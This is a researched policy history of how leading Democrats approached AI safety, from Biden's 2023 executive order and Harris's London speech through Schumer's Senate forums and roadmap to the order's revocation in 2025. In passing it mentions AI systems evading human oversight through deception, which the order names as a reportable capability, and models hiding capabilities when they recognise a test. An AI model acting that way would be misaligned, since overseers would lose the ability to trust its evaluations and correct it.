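# Democratic positions on AI safety, from Biden's 2023 executive order to the opposition of 2025

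## Biden's executive order and Harris's London speech in 2023

Leading Democrats' positions on AI safety took a definite form in the autumn of 2023, when the party held the White House and the Senate. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies about AI. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris explained the administration's thinking in a speech in London. By then, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, was holding closed meetings on possible AI legislation.

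Democrats used the word "safety" for two kinds of concern. Catastrophic risks are possible large-scale dangers from advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons, severe cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems; those that threaten humanity's survival are called existential. Present harms are damage that AI already does to people or institutions, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs, deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video), fraud and disinformation. A person can worry about both, but in 2023 many people who cared about one thought the other a distraction. That May, more than 100 AI professors, along with company executives, signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that taking such risks seriously was no reason to stop talking about present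 harms. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* was blunter, calling wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography the real threat, rather than an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

An executive order lets a president direct federal agencies without a vote in Congress. It has the force of law but is not a statute, so any later president may amend or revoke it, according to *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

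The administration had taken two non-binding steps before the executive order. In October 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public from automated systems. In 2023 fifteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included reporting vulnerabilities in their models and keeping the models secure.

### What the order required

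Biden organized the order around eight principles: safety and security; innovation and competition; support for workers; equity and civil rights; consumer protection; privacy; the government's own use of AI; and American leadership abroad. It gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 specific tasks, according to Laurie Harris and Chris Jaikaran's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). The order's opening paragraph lists risks to national security as well as fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and lost jobs.

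The hardest demand on industry came in section 4.2, printed with the rest of the order in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". Each such company had to keep the government informed about:

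- its current and planned training of such models, including how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, the numbers that determine what a trained model does, and how the company guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-teaming, meaning tests in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, and what the company had done about the results.

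The red-team reports were to follow guidance that the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. The wording covers tests "that the company has conducted" and does not require companies to conduct any.

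The order also required any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that trains on broad data, generally learns without human labeling, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the model's internal numbers) and works across many contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easily modified to do so. The order's examples are substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

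That last clause is evidence of what the administration took seriously. In 2023 many people still treated an AI system that deceives its overseers as science fiction, but Biden included it in a legal definition alongside chemical and biological weapons. A model also met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. This was sensible, because people who have a model's weights can often remove the safeguards with further training.

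Section 4.2 required companies to report to the government, but they did not need a license or anyone's permission to train or release a model. If a company's tests found something alarming, it could meet its duty under this section by telling the government what it had found and any steps it had taken. Any further pressure would have been indirect. The Congressional Research Service cites the analyst Michael Klare's suggestion that bad red-team results might deter large institutional buyers such as the Defense Department.

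The legal basis explains much of this modesty. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 4.2 most likely rested on Title VII of the act, which lets the government compel companies to provide information. Biden did not use the much stronger Title I, which the legal publication Lawfare calls the statute's "core compulsion power". To fit AI into a law about defense supplies, the order refers to ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

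Critics thought even this limited use of the Defense Production Act was a stretch. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* accepts the act as a tool for real crises but warns that overuse endangers its legitimacy when one comes. The objection has some force, because the order does not point to any shortage of AI and the "availability" language reads like a lawyer's justification. But Biden required companies only to provide information, which is about the least a government can ask of an industry whose products it thinks might help someone build a weapon. The practical alternative was a statute, and Congress had not passed one.

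### Where the lines fell

Because nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities before it exists, the order used computing power as a stand-in, at least until the Commerce Department worked out something better. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

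These numbers are easier to grasp with a rule of thumb. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or fragment of a word in the training text. (Roughly two of the six go into making a prediction and four into correcting the model afterwards.) So

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold, so its developer has nothing to report on this test. Trained on 20 trillion tokens, the same model uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. The biological threshold is much lower, at 10^23 operations, which a model with 20 billion parameters would reach after about 830 billion tokens.

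For clusters, the duty applied to machines in a single data center, joined by networking faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. At that maximum, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs are well below that speed, and at 40 percent of it the same job would take about 29 days. The government would therefore know about any site powerful enough to train a reportable model in a few weeks.

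When Biden signed the order, its main threshold probably covered no existing models. Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers' estimates that 10^26 operations was more than anyone had yet used to train a model, with OpenAI's GPT-4 just below. The administration had aimed the rule at the next generation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, rather than at existing products. However, the computing power used to train a model may not match how dangerous it is. Better training techniques let developers get more ability out of the same number of operations, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. The order allowed for this by requiring the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly.

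In Section 4, Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules, this time under emergency economic powers, requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their servers to train large models. The Energy Department was to build tools for testing whether AI could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Federally funded life science researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders, to add a check on one of the physical steps needed to turn a chatbot's advice into a pathogen.

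The order treats present harms differently. Its sections on civil rights, consumers, workers and privacy mostly tell agencies to study a problem, issue guidance or enforce existing laws. In September 2023 the Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, and allied civil rights, labor and consumer groups had asked Biden and Harris to use the order to make the Blueprint binding on federal agencies. They got part of this on 1 November, when the White House released draft guidance that would require agencies to assess the impact of AI systems affecting people's rights or safety, consult the public and offer a way to appeal. The guidance covered federal agencies but not private landlords, banks or employers.

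Most of the topics in Biden's executive order were present harms and economic policy, but the new requirements it placed on AI developers concerned catastrophic risks.

### The speech in London

On 1 November the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened a global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, north of London. The agenda centered on frontier AI and threats to biosecurity, cybersecurity and human control. A few days earlier Sunak had warned of an extreme and unlikely case in which "humanity could lose control of AI completely". ITPro Today reported the warning and contrasted his "doomsday scenarios" with the White House's attention to tangible problems.

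The day before the speech, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, Representative Sara Jacobs of California and 21 Democratic colleagues in Congress sent Vice President Harris a letter. Markey and Jacobs (2023) called global security risks "an important priority" but asked her to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" and to raise algorithms' effects on housing, credit, jobs, education and criminal justice. They cited *AI safety on whose terms?*, an article in the journal Science in which Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. Alondra Nelson had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

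Harris spoke for about 15 minutes to some 250 guests at the US Embassy, the day before she attended the summit. She began her discussion of AI's dangers with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-made bioweapons (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She said people call these existential threats because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity", and that they were "without question" profound and demanded global action.

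Harris then said that other threats were already causing harm, and that to many people these "also feel existential". She asked whether it is not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan, for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, for a young father's family when he is imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, or for democracy when people everywhere can't tell fact from fiction. She therefore defined AI safety as having to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

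The argument depends on the word "existential", which changes meaning halfway through. In the first passage it refers to the survival of the species, and in the second to the ruin of one person's life. If Harris meant that the two are equally large, the comparison fails, because a wrongful imprisonment is terrible but the death of everyone is worse by a factor of billions. The verb "feel" suggests a more modest claim, that these people have as much right to the government's attention as hypothetical future victims do. The democracy example differs from both, since most people would consider damage on that scale a large-scale danger.

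Just before the speech, Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, passed on a White House official's background note to other reporters. The note leaves little doubt that the shift was deliberate. According to the note, when existential threats came up, Harris often asked, "existential to whom?" The official said that many in the debate wanted governments to have "an overriding focus" on catastrophic threats. The United States agreed that those risks were profound, the official added, but Harris was using the visit to argue for acting on other harms as well, and believed "we can and must address both categories of harm".

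Harris then called the companies' voluntary commitments an initial step because, she said, without regulation and strong oversight some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, their communities and democracy. She called for legislation "that strengthens AI safety without stifling innovation" and promised to work with Congress to write AI and privacy protections into law.

Harris also announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST. The Department of Commerce (2023) said the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", and would develop testing standards in support of Biden's order. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists tasks as wide-ranging as her speech, from evaluating dangerous capabilities to writing guidance on watermarks, privacy and algorithmic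 discrimination. The institute would give that guidance to regulators, who would handle enforcement. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director, and within a year a consortium of about 280 members had formed around it.

### Did Harris change the subject?

Harris took a broad, existing American usage of "AI safety" to a summit whose hosts had built the agenda around a narrower one. Whether her speech widened the term's meaning depends on which earlier usage one starts from. According to Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, for most of the previous decade it was the everyday term of a small group worried about largely theoretical catastrophes, while researchers on bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. Nelson told Albergotti that the foundational work had always used a broad definition and that the British were trying to narrow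 it. The Biden administration's own record supports Nelson's account, at least for Washington. As Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety*, the Blueprint's principle of "safe and effective systems" already covered discrimination and bias.

The other reading, which has a fair amount of support in the transcript, is that the speech drew attention away from catastrophic risk. Harris never returned to bioweapons or cyberattacks after the opening passage. She did not mention loss of human control, although the order had named it two days before and Sunak had just given a speech about it. Alongside the speech, ten foundations pledged more than $200 million under headings that covered democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, transparency and international rules, but not catastrophic risk. The press reported the same emphasis. The White House's *VP Harris Outlines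 Administration's Vision for the Future of AI* includes the New York Times headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris".

Even so, it is hard to find a policy that the speech weakened. The order Biden had just signed contained the duty to report test results, the weapons clauses and the rule on large computing clusters, and Harris mentioned the testing requirement in her speech. Evaluating dangerous capabilities was among the new institute's first tasks. The speech changed what the administration talked about abroad more than what it did at home. That still mattered, because allies and the party's legislators look to a vice president's speeches to see what to prioritize.

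Harris's supporters described the shift openly. *Congresswoman Jacobs, Senator Markey Applaud Vice President Harris* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2023) welcomed the "inclusive" definition on the day of the speech and repeated the call for comprehensive laws. The Tech Oversight Project (2023), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published a letter in which nineteen advocacy groups and unions, including the country's two big teachers' unions, thanked Harris for "shifting public attention to these immediate harms".

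The British were more guarded. Politico called the speech a "gentle rebuke" to Sunak's summit in a report that day, which the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024) reproduces, and White House officials made clear that Harris had deliberately included the passage on present harms. Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official for the summit, replied that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown" because companies were already training far more powerful models. Some British executives and lawmakers told Reuters that Washington seemed to be trying to overshadow the event. When Sunak received Harris at Downing Street that evening, he called the speech "incredibly significant".

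People worried about extinction were harsher. The Spectator's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023) accused the vice president of retreating into the familiar language of civil rights when the technology "might kill all of us". The broader complaint about definitions came the following March, in Albergotti's article. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of AI catastrophe, said that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans were different projects and needed different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, asked people to be precise: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

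This seems right as a matter of method. Testing for bioweapons knowledge and auditing a lending algorithm require different experts and different laws, and the order put them in separate sections. Yudkowsky also guessed that people in the AI bias field were broadening the word to end work on preventing extinction, but the administration's conduct in 2023 is poor evidence for that.

Harris also drew criticism from the left. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Brian Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, granted that putting rival camps under one banner was "smart politics", but feared that people harmed by AI would lose by it. He argued that once every problem is treated as a safety problem, the available answers shrink to audits, standards and reporting requirements, and nobody asks whether employers and data companies should have so much power. This description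 broadly fits Executive Order 14110, whose strongest tool was a report to the Commerce Department.

The combined definition also carried a partisan risk. An attendee at a March 2024 meeting of the government's AI advisory committee told Albergotti there was a worry that mixing content moderation with bioweapons would make "AI safety" sound like "woke AI" to conservatives. According to the Washington Examiner (2023), the Republican National Committee was already circulating clips of Harris on the day of her speech, including her line that AI could help fight the climate crisis. The Spectator's reviewer thought AI had so far avoided becoming partisan, but saw at the embassy a first sign of the camps to come. In the reviewer's account, one camp was Elon Musk and the "tech-y right", who believed AI could kill everyone, and the other was Harris and those who thought such talk was a cover for the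 real problem of bias.

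## Schumer's AI forums and the 2024 Senate roadmap

Lasting rules for AI depended on Congress, and Chuck Schumer had started work on them four months before Biden's order. He set out his plan in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, a speech at a Washington think tank in June 2023.

SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Schumer used security to cover job losses as well as the misuse of AI by foreign adversaries and criminals. Accountability covered biased hiring, harm to children and the use of artists' work without payment. Foundations referred to those of democracy, above all elections. Explainability meant that users should be able to learn why an AI system gave a particular answer, and Schumer said Congress needed to "require companies" to make this possible. He placed innovation above all four and called it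 the "north star".

Like Harris a few months later, Schumer warned of both present harms and larger dangers. He listed "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" alongside misinformation and lost jobs, but none of the four principles directly addressed that risk.

Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI, which he argued would "have evolved into something new" by the time Congress acted. At a hearing, witnesses read statements and senators take turns asking questions for five minutes each, often on unrelated issues. Schumer wanted experts who disagreed to sit around one table and do "years of work in a matter of months", after which the committees would write the bills. To keep the effort bipartisan, he led it with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota.

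The four senators held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* that more than 150 experts took part and over 70 senators attended at least one forum. The first forum brought together Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman with union and civil rights leaders. Later forums covered innovation, work, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, copyright and transparency, long-term risks, and national security.

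Industry was well represented throughout the forums. Of the 127 people who attended the first seven, 13 came from labor unions (Miller 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, was among those who questioned whether the forums were open and inclusive enough (Frazier 2024, *The Road to Regulating AI*).

### The forum on doomsday scenarios

The eighth forum, on the morning of 6 December, was about long-term risks and what Schumer called "doomsday scenarios". Seventeen people took part:

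- from AI and robotics companies, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Robert Playter of Boston Dynamics and Vijay Balasubramaniyan of Pindrop;
- from investment firms, Andrew Ng of AI Fund and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz;
- from universities, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Renée Cummings, Alexander Titus and Huey-Meei Chang;
- from other organizations, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, Rocco Casagrande of the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Janet Haven of Data & Society, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO union federation and Okezue Bell of the advocacy group Fidutam.

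In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) promised an hour on the risks and an hour on solutions. He asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen or could surpass the smartest humans, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed down. He said the aim was to consider "what guardrails, if any" the country needed.

He then asked each participant to state, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. P(doom) is slang among AI researchers for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. One participant told Axios that the exercise was "kind of surreal". Schumer declined to give his own number and said that some people were less worried than he had expected, according to Axios' *What to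 know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*.

Bourgon gave a figure in the double digits but told Miller that the exact number mattered little. He considered the odds "unacceptably high" whether they were those of a coin flip or of Russian roulette. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because doom is "not a probability, it's a decision problem". Unlike the weather, the danger from AI will depend on what governments and companies do about it. Omaar also declined to give a number, but she put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical, unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

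Omaar's comparison is weaker than it looks. Physicists had good reasons to dismiss the black hole. One was that cosmic rays have produced more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. Nobody had an equivalent argument for AGI. Russell complained that many people at the forum said there was no risk, but none said they knew how to control such a system.

Russell also said that several participants put their p(doom) at zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. The senators did not publish the answers, so outsiders can't check this. Zero is hard to defend in any case, because it implies that no evidence could change the person's mind.

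Bell and others argued that tackling present harms would also help prevent long-term ones, because discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into much larger harms. That may be true of disinformation, but it is less clear how reducing discrimination, for example by making lending algorithms fairer, would stop someone from making a pathogen.

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) no longer qualified the need for guardrails with "if any". He said "we must create and enforce guardrails" against a race to the bottom by unscrupulous companies, and to address both short-term risks such as bias and disinformation and the long-term risks participants had just discussed. He also said that "progressing research on alignment is key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems". Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and Schumer wanted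 the federal government to help it happen quickly. Few leading Democrats had gone as far in public by then.

### What the four senators recommended

On 15 May 2024 the four senators, calling themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Its clearest recommendation was that Congress raise spending to "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible, with emergency funding to close the gap in the meantime. The senators took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, which had proposed building up to it over three years. The roadmap listed uses for the money, from chip design to the new AI Safety Institute, but did not set a budget for each.

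On long-term risk, the senators asked committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, taking into account "short-, medium-, and long-term risks". Where tests could not measure a system's abilities well enough, committees should explore "proxy metrics", which would include the computing thresholds in Biden's order. The senators also asked committees to define AGI, "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and then develop a policy based on that assessment.

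The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". This was a request, and the companies would presumably have a large say in writing those standards. Before any legal duty to test, the senators said, committees should first work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation of AI models". On liability, they said committees should consider "whether there is a need for additional standards" to hold developers, deployers and users responsible for harm.

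The senators were most grudging about bias. They acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact" and encouraged committees to explore how AI may affect parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". They were firmer that existing civil rights and consumer laws must apply to AI. They wrote that the opacity of some AI "may be unacceptable" where those laws require a clear understanding of how an automated system works.

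In the policy chapters, the senators told committees to "consider" something about 20 times and to "explore" something eight times. They never told a committee outright to impose a requirement on AI developers. They came closest with case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses, "if necessary", and with support for a comprehensive data privacy law, which would cover far more than AI. In June 2023 Schumer had wanted to require explainability, but the senators told committees only "to explore if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary".

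The roadmap also adopted little of Schumer's closing statement at the eighth forum, in December. Its recommendations do not mention alignment research, although the senators backed research on trustworthy AI and on the risks of AI systems' capabilities. The words "existential" and "catastrophic" appear once each, in an appendix summarizing what participants in that forum said. Schumer's statement was his own, whereas the roadmap needed the agreement of two Republicans, which probably explains much of the difference.

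### The reception

The roadmap pleased most industry groups but disappointed most civil society groups. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected the reactions. Alondra Nelson, who had taken part in the second forum, said that a year behind closed doors had produced a document "stripped of our shared values" of public benefit, corporate accountability and fundamental rights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had attended the same forum and helped Nelson write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that the senators had not built on the Blueprint, Biden's order or the administration's rules for federal agencies. He also said they had favored narrow technical research, although participants had repeatedly asked for work on how AI affects society.

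Cody Venzke, senior policy counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), gave the most concrete version of the complaint. He pointed to tenant-screening software, which can attach one person's eviction or criminal record to another person with a similar name, and said such errors fall hardest on Black and Latino people. The ACLU wanted the law to require audits, notice when AI helps make a decision about someone, a human alternative, and an end to the use of systems whose harms nobody can fix. Venzke also faulted the senators for backing more military and intelligence uses of AI with almost no mandatory safeguards.

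These critics had good grounds. Researchers had documented discrimination by algorithms for years, so it was evasive to say that "some have concerns" about it. Some critics understated what the senators wrote about enforcing existing law, but a person wrongly refused a flat needs to know that an algorithm was involved before any law can help, and the roadmap proposed no general right to that information.

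Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, went further, saying the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation into an "industry-dominated process". Their evidence was that lawmakers already had plenty of ideas and that time was running out. They were at least partly right about the effect, since eleven months passed between Schumer's speech and the roadmap, leaving less than eight months of that Congress, with an election in the middle. Their claim is much weaker if it means that Schumer intended to stall. He spent a lot of his own time on the forums, and nobody has shown that a faster process would have won enough votes.

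People worried about catastrophic risk were kinder. In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the senators had asked the right questions but put off answering them. Mowshowitz was dismayed that they left out loss of human control altogether. But they judged systems by their capabilities rather than their intended use, and discussed export controls on powerful AI, security features built into chips, and even classifying the most dangerous systems, like nuclear secrets. Mowshowitz concluded, "At bare minimum, it is not a loss." Mowshowitz's main worry was too much faith in tests, since a model might not show a capability only because the testers prompted it badly, or because it recognized the test and hid what it could do.

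The Future of Life Institute praised the senators' "remarkable grasp of the critical questions" but feared that leaving the answers to committees would delay laws until it was too late. The senators had formed their group partly because AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee", but they were now handing the subject back to the committees. The institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) outlined possible binding rules. Independent auditors would examine the most advanced models and could forbid their release, and developers would need a license. A model would count as one of the most advanced if it passed any of several thresholds, including 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order.

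Some readers thought the senators' package went too far. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, liked much of it but criticized provisions "tuned to grapple with overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

Schumer replied that his critics had misunderstood the purpose of the group's work, which was meant to "supplement, not supplant" that of the committees (Roll Call, *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*, 2024). He told the Senate that it could get things done only through bipartisanship, which meant compromise, but that "getting nothing done is a worse alternative". *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that he expected each committee to turn its part into legislation, starting with rules on deepfakes in elections. He would not hold everything back for one large bill, and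 he hoped to pass bills by the end of the year.

The vote counts supported Schumer's approach, since Democrats held 51 of the Senate's 100 seats, most bills needed 60 votes, and Republicans controlled the House. But bipartisan agreement to "consider" something is weak evidence of whether the same senators would vote to require it. A vote on a short bill requiring developers to test their largest models, for example, would have measured their support directly. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already proposed a stricter bipartisan plan.

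### What became law

Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts* that, by the end of July, two Senate committees had approved AI bills and the full Senate had unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, against sexually explicit deepfakes. The House never passed it. Opponents also blocked two bills on election deepfakes that Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, brought to the Senate floor.

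That left the annual defense act, which Congress nearly always passes and which therefore attracts other proposals. Biden signed it on 23 December 2024, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025) records. Negotiators had left out the CREATE AI Act, a bill the roadmap endorsed by name, which would have given researchers a permanent shared pool of computing power and data (Mondaq's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* describes the omission). But the list of AI provisions compiled by ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, shows that several matched the roadmap's requests:

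- The senators had asked whether Congress needed notifications about autonomous weapons. The act requires annual reports to the defense committees on any that the Pentagon approves or deploys.
- They had asked for more computing capacity and AI training in the Defense Department, and the act provides for both.
- They had asked for a way to decide when an AI system would be too dangerous in an adversary's hands. The act tells a Defense Department council to identify such models, plan how to keep adversaries from getting them, and recommend legislation.

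The roadmap may not be the reason the defense act included AI provisions, since Congress had put some in the previous year's act too. That earlier act created a competition for tools to detect and watermark AI-generated content, according to Tech Policy Press' *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress*.

The council's new task was the provision most relevant to frontier models, but it placed no duty on the companies that build them. Another provision stated that AI should not undermine human decisions about using nuclear weapons. That provision concerns a catastrophic risk but not the development of AI models. The law firm Mintz concluded in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) that the act's AI provisions "do not substantially regulate the use of AI".

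The roadmap's other main proposals lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Congress had not provided the $32 billion a year or passed a comprehensive privacy law, and it had set no rules on testing, liability or AGI. VCU RISE, an institute at Virginia Commonwealth University, cites a Brennan Center count of more than 150 AI bills introduced over the two years, none of which became law. With Trump about to take office, the reporting duties in Biden's order were still the main federal obligation on companies training frontier models.

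## Democratic responses in 2025 to the revoked order and the proposed ban on state AI laws

Republicans had been promising to end those duties since July 2024, when the Republican Party (2024) pledged in its platform to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order" and called for AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The party accused the order of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. It did not specify those ideas. It probably meant the sections on equity and civil rights, since checking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is not obviously left-wing, but Republicans promised to repeal the whole order.

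The platform Democrats approved on 19 August 2024, four weeks after Biden left the race, still referred to his second term (WHYY, *Democrats approve a platform that mentions Biden’s ‘second term’*, 2024). The Democratic National Committee (2024) gave AI seven paragraphs. It listed harms that were already occurring, with people using AI to "clone voices, commit fraud, institutionalize bias, and undermine democracy". The party promised to ban voice impersonations, add protections in areas such as health care and housing, and fund the AI Safety Institute's work on "evaluating dangerous capabilities". The platform did not specify those capabilities.

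The Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) complained that, apart from the ban on voice impersonations, the party was relying on guidelines that companies could ignore. The center wanted binding safety laws and observed that nobody relies on voluntary guidelines to keep airplanes in the air. Four Democratic senators, Richard Blumenthal, Jack Reed, Amy Klobuchar and John Hickenlooper, had already accepted the need for mandatory testing by outsiders. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia had told Time that even a tiny chance of human extinction deserved attention, because "one in a 1000 happens". The platform's AI passage did not go that far, and it did not ask Congress to write Biden's reporting rule into law, which would have protected the rule from the repeal that Republicans were promising.

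### What the revocation ended

On 20 January 2025, hours after his inauguration, Trump kept his promise to revoke Biden's AI order. It was one of nearly 80 executive actions he canceled at once, according to Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, ordering officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend whatever did not fit the new policy. Trump wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", as quoted in the Star Tribune's *Trump signs executive order on developing artificial intelligence ‘free from ideological bias’* (2025). He gave a group of advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, 180 days to write an action plan.

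The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) notes that, by the Biden administration's own account, agencies had already met their goals under the order, apart from a few with deadlines in 2025. Their reports and recommendations would probably stand unless replaced. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the revocation on 20 January halted unfinished rulemaking and ended the requirement that companies give the government their safety-test results. That requirement was the order's main demand on the companies building frontier models.

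The budget office's rules for how federal agencies use AI were separate documents, so they did not lapse with the order, but Trump's officials could now rewrite them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on the Blueprint, had warned that without them "we will have no protections at all". He also expected companies to put off safety measures. He told IAPP that the industry had long argued it could manage many of the risks voluntarily, and that the country was now running "a live experiment" that would show whether the industry was right.

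The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation of Biden's order because its legal authority did not come from the order. Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* describes the institute as a creation of the order, but *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that the Commerce Department had set it up under its own long-standing powers. In the summer of 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". It kept some support in both parties. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties asked about its future at a hearing, and that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, planned a bill to give it a basis in law.

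Elected Democrats seem to have said very little about the revocation at the time. The clearest protest came from a former official, Alondra Nelson, in the Center for American Progress' *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, talked to reporters about AI the following week, but he focused on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had alarmed Washington. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quotes him on the need to consider "how we preclude China from getting our most cutting-edge frontier models". Biden's order had required companies to report how they guarded their model weights, so Trump had just ended a rule directly relevant to Warner's concern.

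Democrats may have said little about the repeal because everyone expected it, Trump canceled dozens of other measures on the same day, and Congress gets no vote when a president revokes an executive order. Saying so little is still some evidence about their priorities, because senators can issue press releases on any subject. Democrats spoke out far more in June about the proposed ban on state AI laws.

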